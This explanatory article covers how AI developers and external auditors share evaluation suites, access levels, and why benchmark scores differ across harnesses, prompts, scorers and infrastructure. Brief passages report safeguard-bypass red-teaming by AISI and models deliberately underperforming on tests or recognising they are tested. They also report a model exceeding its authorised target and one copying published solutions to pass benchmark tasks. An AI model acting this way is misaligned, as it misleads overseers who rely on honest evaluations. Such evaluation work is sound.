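# Shared evaluation suites between AI developers and external auditors

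## What is shared, between whom, and with what access

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving it an input and applying a rule to its output. Developers, the companies that train the most capable models, test their own models before release and use the results to decide what safeguards each model needs. Outside bodies test many of the same models and publish their own findings. Both use evaluation suites, which are sets of tasks with instructions, scoring rules and a procedure for running them. People call a suite a benchmark when they use it to compare models. Developers and outside bodies often run the same suite on the same model and still disagree about what the model can do.

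In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for stricter outside checks, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer knows its systems from the inside but has a commercial interest in the verdict, while outsiders without that interest often lack the access they need to judge a risk. People commonly call these outsiders auditors, but few of them have anything like the powers of the accountants who audit a company's books.

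### One task, from prompt to score

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude developer Anthropic, includes a small coding task. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to work through many steps, has to fix a security hole that lets people log in to a program when the password field is empty.

A language model only produces text, so it needs software called a harness to do any of this. The harness puts the task description into the model's prompt and lists the available tools, which in this case are for reading files, editing them and running tests. When the model writes a request to open a file, the harness opens it and passes the contents back. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or exhausts its budget, which is the number of tokens (short chunks of text) or attempts, or the amount of time or money, that the evaluator allows. Some authors write "scaffold"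 instead of "harness". Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the outer software that launches tasks, records them and adds up results, but OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "harness" only for the layer that interacts directly with the model. This narrower meaning is more useful when two parties compare scores.

For scoring, Anthropic's example uses two short test programs to check that the repaired software rejects an empty password and a missing one. To show the range of possible graders, it also includes a second language model that marks the code against a quality rubric, automatic tools that scan the code for errors, and checks that the security log recorded a blocked login and that the agent ran the tests. The evaluator sets a rule for combining the results, which may require a pass from every grader or a minimum weighted total. A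 repair that blocks both logins but doesn't log them will pass if only the two test programs count, but fail if every check must pass.

Each attempt is a trial, and evaluators usually run several because a model's output varies from one run to the next. If an agent succeeds in 75% of trials and gets three tries, the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, about 42%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%. Evaluators can reasonably report either figure for the same agent.

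Developers and auditors also need to specify which version of the model is being tested. Developers save many versions, called checkpoints, during training. An auditor who starts work weeks before a release may have a different checkpoint from the one customers eventually use. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys developers' safety practices, that outside testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI's playbook uses the word "configuration" for the exact system and conditions under test. A score applies to a particular configuration, so the statement "o3 scored 60%" is incomplete unless it specifies the configuration.

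### Three kinds of sharing

The loosest arrangement is a public benchmark that developers and auditors each run themselves. A typical example is GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Developers quote their scores on it when they release a model, and NIST, the US standards agency, has used data from 22 models on it and two other benchmarks to study the uncertainty in such scores. The two sides share the questions but may share nothing else, since each chooses its own prompts, harness and budget.

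In a second arrangement, the auditor brings its own suite and the developer supplies the model. The nonprofit evaluator METR did this in June 2026, when it ran its Time Horizon 1.1 suite of software tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI provided two versions of the model, the raw text of the model's reasoning, a guide to setting up its Codex harness, and answers to a questionnaire. The auditor can keep its tasks private in this arrangement, which makes the answers less likely to end up in training data, but the developer cannot easily check the result.

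In the third arrangement, an outsider runs or reviews the developer's internal suite. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's released models. More often, the outsider runs no tests and only reviews documents, as METR did with the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research and development.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose. "Confirmation" means repeating a developer's tests or examining its methods and reasoning, "robustness" means assessors applying their own methods, and "supplementation" means providing expertise or staff the developer lacks. The Forum says exact repetition is hard because it may require both a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rubrics, and assessors often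 cannot get both.

These arrangements differ in what could explain a disagreement over results. When two parties run a public benchmark and get different numbers, the cause may be anything that each of them supplied. When an auditor's private suite gives worse results than the developer's, the auditor's tasks may have been harder. Only repeating the developer's evaluation exactly keeps the tasks, prompts and scoring the same, and this is the least common arrangement because it requires the most from the developer.

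### The auditors

Most countries legally require large companies to have their accounts audited, give auditors the right to see the financial records, and put auditors under a regulator, but AI has no equivalent. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that participation was voluntary, that contracts were mostly bespoke and confidential, and that evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access. They wrote that frontier AI auditing, in their strict sense of the term, did not yet exist.

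METR is the evaluator that appears most often in developers' reports. It measures what AI agents can do unaided and, more recently, whether they might act against their developers' wishes and whether anyone would notice. METR says it is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free tokens from them. That makes it more financially independent than an accounting firm, which is paid by the client it audits. But METR cannot demand documents, and it has said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. In its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, it also said that readers should not treat the work as formal oversight.

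Apollo Research specialises in deception by AI models, where a model hides its intentions or deliberately does badly on a test when a good result would count against it. Unlike an accountant, who must give an opinion on the accounts as a whole, Apollo answers questions it has agreed on with a developer, using material the developer provides.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do similar work. Both were originally called "AI Safety Institutes", and both can call on national security specialists whom a nonprofit could not easily hire. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes its agreements with both as voluntary. CAISI is part of NIST and so also writes guidance, including a draft from January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which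 developers and outside evaluators do not have to follow. By November 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Government evaluators have to consider their independence from the government as well as from the developers they evaluate.

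Of the five, the research organisation Epoch AI works least like an accountant. It benchmarks models already on sale and publishes the scores, mostly using the access any paying customer has. It therefore needs no permission to test them, and it usually sees nothing that the public could not.

### What access allows

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) borrowed terms from software testing and added two of their own, "outside-the-box" and "de facto white-box". The second describes the access of an auditor who can run any procedure on a model but cannot take a copy of it. The table also uses some machine-learning terms. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, its activations are the intermediate values it computes while processing an input, and gradients show how a small change in the input or the weights would change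 the output. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new data.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs, reads outputs | Running test sets; searching for prompts that make the model misbehave |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each output token | Estimating rare behaviour without thousands of samples; attacks that use the probabilities as a guide |
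| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, with freedom to fine-tune | Bringing out dormant abilities; stronger attacks; studying the mechanism behind a behaviour |
| Outside-the-box | Training details, code, data, internal test results, logs, answers from staff | Checking the developer's methods; tracing a fault to its source; aiming tests at gaps |

Token probabilities help auditors detect rare dangerous answers. If a model has a 1% chance of choosing a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question, an auditor with only black-box access could ask a hundred times and still have a more than one in three chance of never seeing it. An auditor who can read the probabilities would see the 1% after asking once.

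Outside-the-box access provides a different kind of material from white-box access, not a further level of it. An auditor can have extensive outside-the-box material but use the model only through a chat window, or have full use of the weights without knowing what data went into them. How much an auditor can establish from outputs alone is disputed.

The borders between the other categories are less firm than the table suggests. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, and reserves "white-box" for access that also lets auditors change the training objective. It also classes as black-box several kinds of access that ordinary customers never get: early checkpoints, versions without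 the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the raw reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Under this scheme, two auditors may both report "black-box access" when one had only a public account and the other could read the full reasoning trace. An itemised list of access, like the one METR gave for GPT-5.6 Sol, is more informative than the label.

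The time evaluators have with a model also limits what they can test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, a team can run its existing tests but can seldom build a harness suited to the new model or find out why a run failed.

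### From early GPT-4 versions to embedded evaluators

The first well-known case was in 2023, when OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The team tested several early versions under a non-disclosure agreement but could not fine-tune any of them. It never had access to the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote in its documentation that to judge the released model's risky abilities reliably, evaluators would need to test that final version and do their own fine-tuning. METR later described the exercise as an informal pilot of what an audit might involve.

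Governments became involved in 2024. The American and British institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November, the first exercise of its kind according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation by US, UK AI Safety*, and OpenAI's o1 a month later. Each institute ran its own tests, as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* explains. On cybersecurity, o1 did better than the best older model in the American tests but worse in the British ones. The American suite had 40 public challenges, of which o1 solved 45% and the best older model 35%. The British suite had 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and at the "apprentice" level of difficulty o1 solved 36% and the best older model 46%.

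Neither gap supports a strong conclusion. The American one is four challenges out of 40, and the institutes warned that small differences could fall within the margin of error. The model they received also often made mistakes when calling tools and formatting its output, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. They said a version better tuned for tool use might do better on many of the tests. Still, a reader who saw only one of the two results would have misjudged how settled the question was.

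Auditors' access deepened in the second half of 2025. According to OpenAI, METR and Apollo have used reasoning traces in their evaluations of its models since GPT-5. A trace can show whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability, refused, or recognized that it was being tested. The final answer may look the same in all three cases. In early 2026, four developers also gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

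Developers have recently begun placing outside evaluators inside their companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them, voluntarily, to outside audits. In October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, but withheld customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. OpenAI followed in November with an agreement covering four organisations: METR, Apollo, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says OpenAI may share model checkpoints, source code and training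 data with them, among other things, depending on the assessment. Transluce's job is to look for gaps in OpenAI's internal suite of alignment tests.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but some researchers think the programme falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the pre-approved list, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

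## Why two runs of one benchmark give different scores

Anyone who runs a public benchmark must choose, among other things, which tasks to include and how to connect to the model. Epoch AI concluded in a newsletter article on why benchmarking is hard that these choices make any two scores on the same benchmark difficult to compare. Measurements from 2026 have made it clearer which choices matter most.

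Many of the measurements come from two benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each, and the model needs no tools to answer them. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent 500 tasks, taken from problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the agent gets the project's code and the text of the report, edits the code, and passes if the project's tests then succeed.

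### Tasks left out

Running all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks is difficult because each one needs an old version of a project and the software libraries it depended on at the time, and some of these combinations break on some machines. Evaluators often drop the tasks that don't work. OpenAI reported scores on 477 tasks. Anthropic ran 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. Epoch runs 484, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains.

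Suppose a model solves 382 of the 477 tasks, and the developer reports 80.1%. Its score on all 500 tasks could be anywhere from 76.4% (382/500), if it would have failed all 23 missing tasks, to 81.0% (405/500), if it would have solved them all. A rival that scored 79% on all 500 tasks could therefore be better or worse. That 4.6-point range is wide for this benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that the best score rose 6 points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

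OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports a score of 54.6% for GPT-4.1 and gives a lower bound of 52.1%, which counts the 23 omitted tasks as failures. The true effect of omitting them is probably much smaller, because OpenAI dropped the tasks for technical reasons, not because the model found them hard. Of the 16 tasks that Epoch AI excludes, models had already solved 11 at least once on the leaderboard run by the benchmark's creators. Leaving out all 16 would have moved GPT-5 Mini's score there from 59.9% to 59.8%. OpenAI published the names of its 23 tasks and left out the same ones for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, so the omission doesn't distort a comparison between those two models.

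### Prompt and sampling settings

Even for a multiple-choice test, evaluators tend to write their own code. Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond. All four contain the same 198 questions, but they differ in the instructions around the questions and in the system message, a standing instruction that comes before the question. They also differ in temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks each token. At 0, the model always picks the most probable token.

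| Implementation | What the prompt asks for | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Step-by-step thinking | None | 0 for models reached over the internet |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Step-by-step thinking, then a last line with "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | A final answer of A, B, C or D | None | 1.0 |
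| Groq's openbench | A last line with "Answer:" and a letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Epoch then ran gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, with different prompts and temperatures. Its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Six points is about 12 of the 198 questions, and scores varied over a similar range when Epoch repeated a single implementation. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the prompt or the temperature made any difference.

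In October 2024, Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA-Diamond, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% (±3 points) over 16 runs. Epoch suspected a difference in settings but could not identify it, because evaluators often don't publish their prompt and temperature. The prompt may explain the gap, since Epoch says prompts mattered more for earlier models.

On agentic benchmarks, a prompt can help one model and not another. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) says that OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt on SWE-bench Verified that stressed checking solutions thoroughly, and that the same prompt did not help OpenAI's older model o3. An auditor who tested GPT-5 without that prompt might well get a lower score.

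An agent's score can change between runs even at temperature 0, because the agent takes many steps and one different word early on can lead it to a different file. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two harnesses. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation, roughly how far a typical run's score is from the average, was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

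### The harness

According to Epoch AI, the choice of harness affects benchmark scores more than any other setup choice. On SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

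Two harnesses can differ in the tools they offer, the length of their instructions, and how they shorten a conversation that has grown too long for the model. Few of the studies that report large score gaps between harnesses ran any combination of model and harness more than once, so some of the gap may be ordinary variation between runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that offers only a command line, and then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Changing the harness also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%.

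One of their results shows how easily a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 easier tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a gap that would have passed a standard test of statistical significance. With both runs combined, no difference was significant.

Liu and Han found large effects only for particular pairs of model and harness. On the easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The likely cause is that OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, doesn't prompt the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. In OpenCode, 34 of Qwen's attempts ended this way, and all but one failed. But on the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. An auditor therefore can't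 correct for a harness by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks from *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. Scores in a model's best and worst harness differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking work, the harness had a modest effect on quality and a large effect on running time, and no harness was consistently best for both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

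There is some evidence that weaker models depend more on their harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) covers ten models, seven harnesses and 274 tasks. With a pass mark of 0.8, the higher a model's average score, the less its pass rate varied between harnesses (a correlation of −0.73). When a pass required full marks, the correlation was close to zero (+0.16).

Small samples make harness effects hard to judge. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used 15 customer-service tasks from the tau-bench benchmark. Switching harness moved GPT-4o's average score by 0.267, or four tasks, but rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 in an unchanged setup moved its score by 0.133, or two tasks.

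Harnesses also affect tests of model behaviour, which are a large part of many auditors' work. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 cases involving a bank's rules of conduct. In a harness with a reviewer, qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly, the best result of the four models. When it could reach the rules only through a search tool, it handled 82.1% correctly, the worst result of the four. The exact ranking is uncertain because the margins of error overlap for models ranked next to each other, but this model's drop is statistically significant.

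A gap of 10 or 15 points between harnesses is larger than anything Bjarnason and colleagues saw from reruns, so it is probably real for the model tested. A gap of 2 or 3 points between single runs is weak evidence of a real difference.

### The machine the agent works on

An agent that installs software and runs tests needs memory and processor time, and the evaluator decides how much it gets. Anthropic saw the effect of this when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) explains that the company's system shut down any task that exceeded this amount even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed it briefly.

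Anthropic then ran one Claude model at six resource levels, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same harness and tasks. The score rose by 6 points across that range. Raising resources to three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes. The share of tasks lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely moved because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose faster than the errors fell. The agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing a large data-science package where a leaner agent would write the formulas itself. Generous and strict limits therefore test somewhat different skills.

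On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, giving the agent five times as much memory raised its score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic has also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the servers that run the model, though it has not measured the effect. A developer can avoid this by reserving hardware for its tests, but an outside evaluator can't easily do so. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the setups are documented and match. Terminal-Bench later used Anthropic's method to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

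Internet access can affect scores far more than memory does. While repairing SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied published solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are almost 16% of the benchmark's original 731 tasks.

### The scorer

Two evaluators can also give the same output different marks. The simplest scorers look for an answer in a fixed form, such as "Answer: C", and mark correct answers in any other form as wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, where guessing scores about 25%, Epoch AI recorded an average of 15% for the older model Yi-34B-Chat because it often got the format wrong. OpenAI found that using a second model to pick out the answer raised GPT-4o's score from about 46% to 54%, but changed GPT-4.1's by less than one percentage point.

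When a model grades the replies, the score also depends on which model is used. MultiChallenge, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, tests whether a model makes proper use of information from earlier in a conversation. Its default grader is GPT-4o, which OpenAI found often marked replies wrongly. When OpenAI used o3-mini as the grader instead, GPT-4.1 rose from 38.3% to 46.2% and GPT-4o rose from 27.8% to 39.9%, which cut GPT-4.1's lead from 10.5 points to 6.3. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4.1 highlighted the 10.5-point lead. OpenAI later reported 69.6% for GPT-5 using the o3-mini grader, so that score should be compared with GPT-4.1's 46.2%, not 38.3%.

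Test programs are more consistent than a judge, but they can be faulty too. Before marking a solution, SWE-bench Pro's original scorer tried to update certain test files. The update failed if the agent had edited the same lines, even when a correct solution required the edit. According to Dan and colleagues, a total of 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed for this reason. After the repair, none did.

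### The number of trials

Averaging several runs reduces the noise in the score. If the score from a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of n runs has a standard deviation of 1.5/√n, which is 0.75 points for 4 runs, 0.67 for 5 and 0.3 for 25. Going from 5 runs to 25 makes the score more precise but does not systematically raise or lower it.

Other ways of combining trials do shift the score. A model that answers a question many times and submits its most common answer will usually do better than one that answers once. OpenAI reported results of this kind on AIME, a mathematics contest, but used 64 answers per question for o1 and only 8 for o3.

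NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark (benchmark accuracy) from its accuracy on all questions like them (generalized accuracy). Repeated trials can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy very precise, but generalized accuracy stays uncertain when the benchmark has only 198 questions. Evaluators need only benchmark accuracy to check whether two runs of the same questions agree. The usual formula for the margin of error treats the questions as a random sample, which makes the margin too wide for this comparison. An auditor who uses that formula may dismiss a real difference from the developer's score as noise.

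### The interface and the host

Evaluators usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Most services accept requests in OpenAI's Chat Completions format, so an evaluator can test many models with the same code, but some models may score lower this way than through other interfaces. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's report of scores up to 3% higher on SWE-bench Verified with its Responses interface, and the Chinese developer MiniMax's report of a 23-point difference on tau-bench with its own interface.

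Many companies host copies of open-weight models, and the evaluator's choice of host can also change the score. Epoch sent the GPQA-Diamond questions to several hosts, averaging four runs for each and keeping everything else constant. Scores differed between hosts for every model it tried. Some hosts cut answers short, returned nothing, or rejected requests when too many arrived at once. Amazon's Bedrock service, which Epoch reached through an intermediary called OpenRouter, did not receive the setting for how much gpt-oss should reason, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same. Hosts had more trouble with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the established Qwen3.

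In this experiment, Epoch retried a failed request up to three times, then marked the question wrong if it still failed. Epoch normally resolves all errors before publishing results on its benchmarking pages, so the experiment shows what can happen when an evaluator doesn't notice them. Independent evaluators are especially likely to encounter these errors because they want to test new models quickly, and hosting is least reliable just after a release.

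### How three developers ran SWE-bench Verified

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published scores on SWE-bench Verified, each with its own setup.

| Model | Tasks | Tools, reasoning and trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Claude 4 | 500 | No planning tool; reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Apparently the same setup as Claude 4; average of 5 trials |
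| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning on; average of 25 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort; average of 5 trials |
| OpenAI models from o3-mini to GPT-5 | 477 | Average of 4 trials for o3-mini; extra prompt for GPT-5 |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Command line, file tool and submit tool; average of 10 trials |

The planning tool was new. Anthropic had given Claude 3.5 Sonnet only a command line and an editing tool, and had let it work until it ended the task itself or filled its context window.

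The different numbers of trials matter little. If a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an average over 4 trials and an average over 5 will rarely differ by more than 2 points by chance. The missing tasks could change a score by a few points at most. The changes in tools and reasoning are the serious problem, because their effect has no such limit and a reader can't subtract it without results for the same model in both setups. They also affect comparisons between one company's models. Part of the difference between the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 may come from Anthropic's decision to turn reasoning on. OpenAI used the same task list throughout, so its models are easier to compare with each other than with other companies' models.

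Independent evaluators change their setups too. In February 2026 Epoch AI overhauled its harness, machines and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. Epoch retested key models, gave the new setup its own version number, and now leaves the old results out of its default graph.

The same problem affects newer benchmarks. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash model evaluation* (2026) gives a SWE-bench Pro score averaged over five runs in an internal version of Antigravity, Google's harness. An auditor without that version can't repeat the runs exactly. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, by contrast, Google used the benchmark's default harness.

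### One harness for every model, or each developer's own

Some evaluators try to solve this by running every model in the same harness. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, uses a plain command-line harness called Terminus-2, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives fair comparison as the reason. The SWE-bench team uses mini-SWE-agent for one of its leaderboards and says it does not tune the setup to raise scores. Epoch AI warns that adapting a harness to each model can turn into optimising for the benchmark. Small adjustments would be enough to change the order of the top models. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard that also uses mini-SWE-agent, the six best models scored between 95.4% and 97.0%.

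The case for custom harnesses is that a common one may not suit every model equally well. Developers train models to work with particular tools, so a model may do badly in an unfamiliar harness for reasons that have little to do with its ability. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on the records of one harness lost as much as 29 points in another, while models without that training varied far less. They also cite a harness that scored 19.1% with minimal code connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full connection. Epoch thinks a standard harness is usually enough for comparing models, but that finding out what the best systems can do requires products like Claude Code.

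The choice of harness can change which model scores higher. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists Claude Fable 5 at 83.8% in Claude Code and 80.5% in Terminus 2. GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's Codex harness, falls between them at 83.2%. Each score has a margin of error of more than 2 points, so neither ranking is strong evidence that one model is better.

Evaluators can also run both kinds of harness, as Epoch now does for some models on SWE-bench Verified. Comparing a model's two scores helps show how much of a disagreement between a developer and an auditor comes from the harness, but only if the test has enough tasks. Liu and Han calculated that an evaluator would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time with 45 tasks, but would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five with 445 tasks. They recommend publishing a rerun of the same setup next to every harness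 comparison.

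## What developers and auditors each take a score to show

A developer and an auditor can run a test the same way and still draw different conclusions from the score. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to state which of three claims their test supports: what a model can do, how it compares with other models, or how well its safeguards work. Each claim needs a different setup, and a score meant to support one claim can mislead a reader who takes it as evidence for another.

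### The three claims

A capability claim is about the best a model can do, so the evaluator should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance or its worst behaviour. With too little elicitation, a low score may reflect a weakness in the evaluator's setup rather than in the model.

A comparison needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model, and either one shared harness or a small set chosen in advance. OpenAI's example is METR's time horizon, which is METR's estimate of how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths, compares its success rate with the time skilled people need, and fits a curve to find the 50% point. It mostly uses two harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees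 the result and repeats. In Triframe, before every action, one copy of the model advises on strategy, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. When METR expanded its tasks and changed its testing software, it retested models to keep their results comparable.

To support a claim that safeguards work, testers need to try the strongest attack that a given kind of attacker could carry out. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse, its experts found a single trick that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding product, to build a harness that applied the trick automatically throughout a long task. Testers who only typed harmful requests into a chat window might have concluded that the safeguards worked.

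Someone who reads a comparison as a capability claim may underrate a model, because the shared harness may lack a feature the model needs. When each model is tested in a setup tuned to it, a higher score may reflect better tuning rather than greater ability. A safeguard test is weak evidence about ability, since a model that refuses to write an attack program may well be able to write one. Its result also applies only to the attacker it simulates. The test can miss what experts could do if the testers use amateur methods, or exaggerate the danger if they have more money and time than real attackers.

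AISI uses different setups for different claims about the same models. To track progress on its suite of short cybersecurity tasks, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this limit understates what the models can do. Without it, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. On its cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that models attack, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens.

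OpenAI's playbook doesn't cover tests of what a model tends to do, such as whether it oversteps its instructions. OpenAI says more work is needed on how harnesses affect those tests.

### What developers use scores for

During development, a team uses benchmarks to check whether a new version of a model beats the last one, so the exact score matters little. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, compares this use to a compass. He cites a 2019 study in which researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed, so a developer choosing between two models would usually have made the same choice with either set. Koyejo adds that rankings can also become unreliable, for example when some developers train for a benchmark more than others. A team that misreads a score at this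 stage may waste a training run, but the harm falls mostly on the team itself.

Developers also use scores in advertising. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, it said the model came within one point of Anthropic's Fable 5 on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, while taking 61% less time and costing about half as much.

Safety comparisons are harder to interpret. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called Astra its most aligned model and reported results from a test with difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This shows that Astra did better on the test, but not how often it would overstep in ordinary use.

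The highest-stakes use of a score is deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. To conclude that a model is below the threshold, the developer needs an upper bound on the model's ability, which can come from tests that the model fails despite good elicitation but not from tests that it passes.

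Developers are running out of tests that their models fail. A METR employee's personal post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), gives Claude Opus 4.6 as an example. Anthropic had used evaluations to show that earlier models lacked the abilities that would put them at ASL-4, a stricter level of its safety policy, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of those evaluations. Anthropic then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and they said no. The researchers knew the job well, but as the post points out, outsiders may distrust a company's survey of its own staff.

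### Codex or the auditor's own harness

OpenAI asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex. The main argument for this is that many people use the models through Codex, so an auditor who tests a model through a bare interface may miss abilities that customers can already use. A low score from a weaker setup than the one on sale is therefore poor evidence that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

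METR, by contrast, got a lower score with the developer's harness than with its own. In November 2025, it estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's harness, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. In Codex, OpenAI's harness, the estimate was under an hour. METR called the Codex result preliminary because its infrastructure did not let it run Codex on exactly the same tasks. It suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for slightly different ways of working from those METR's tasks require.

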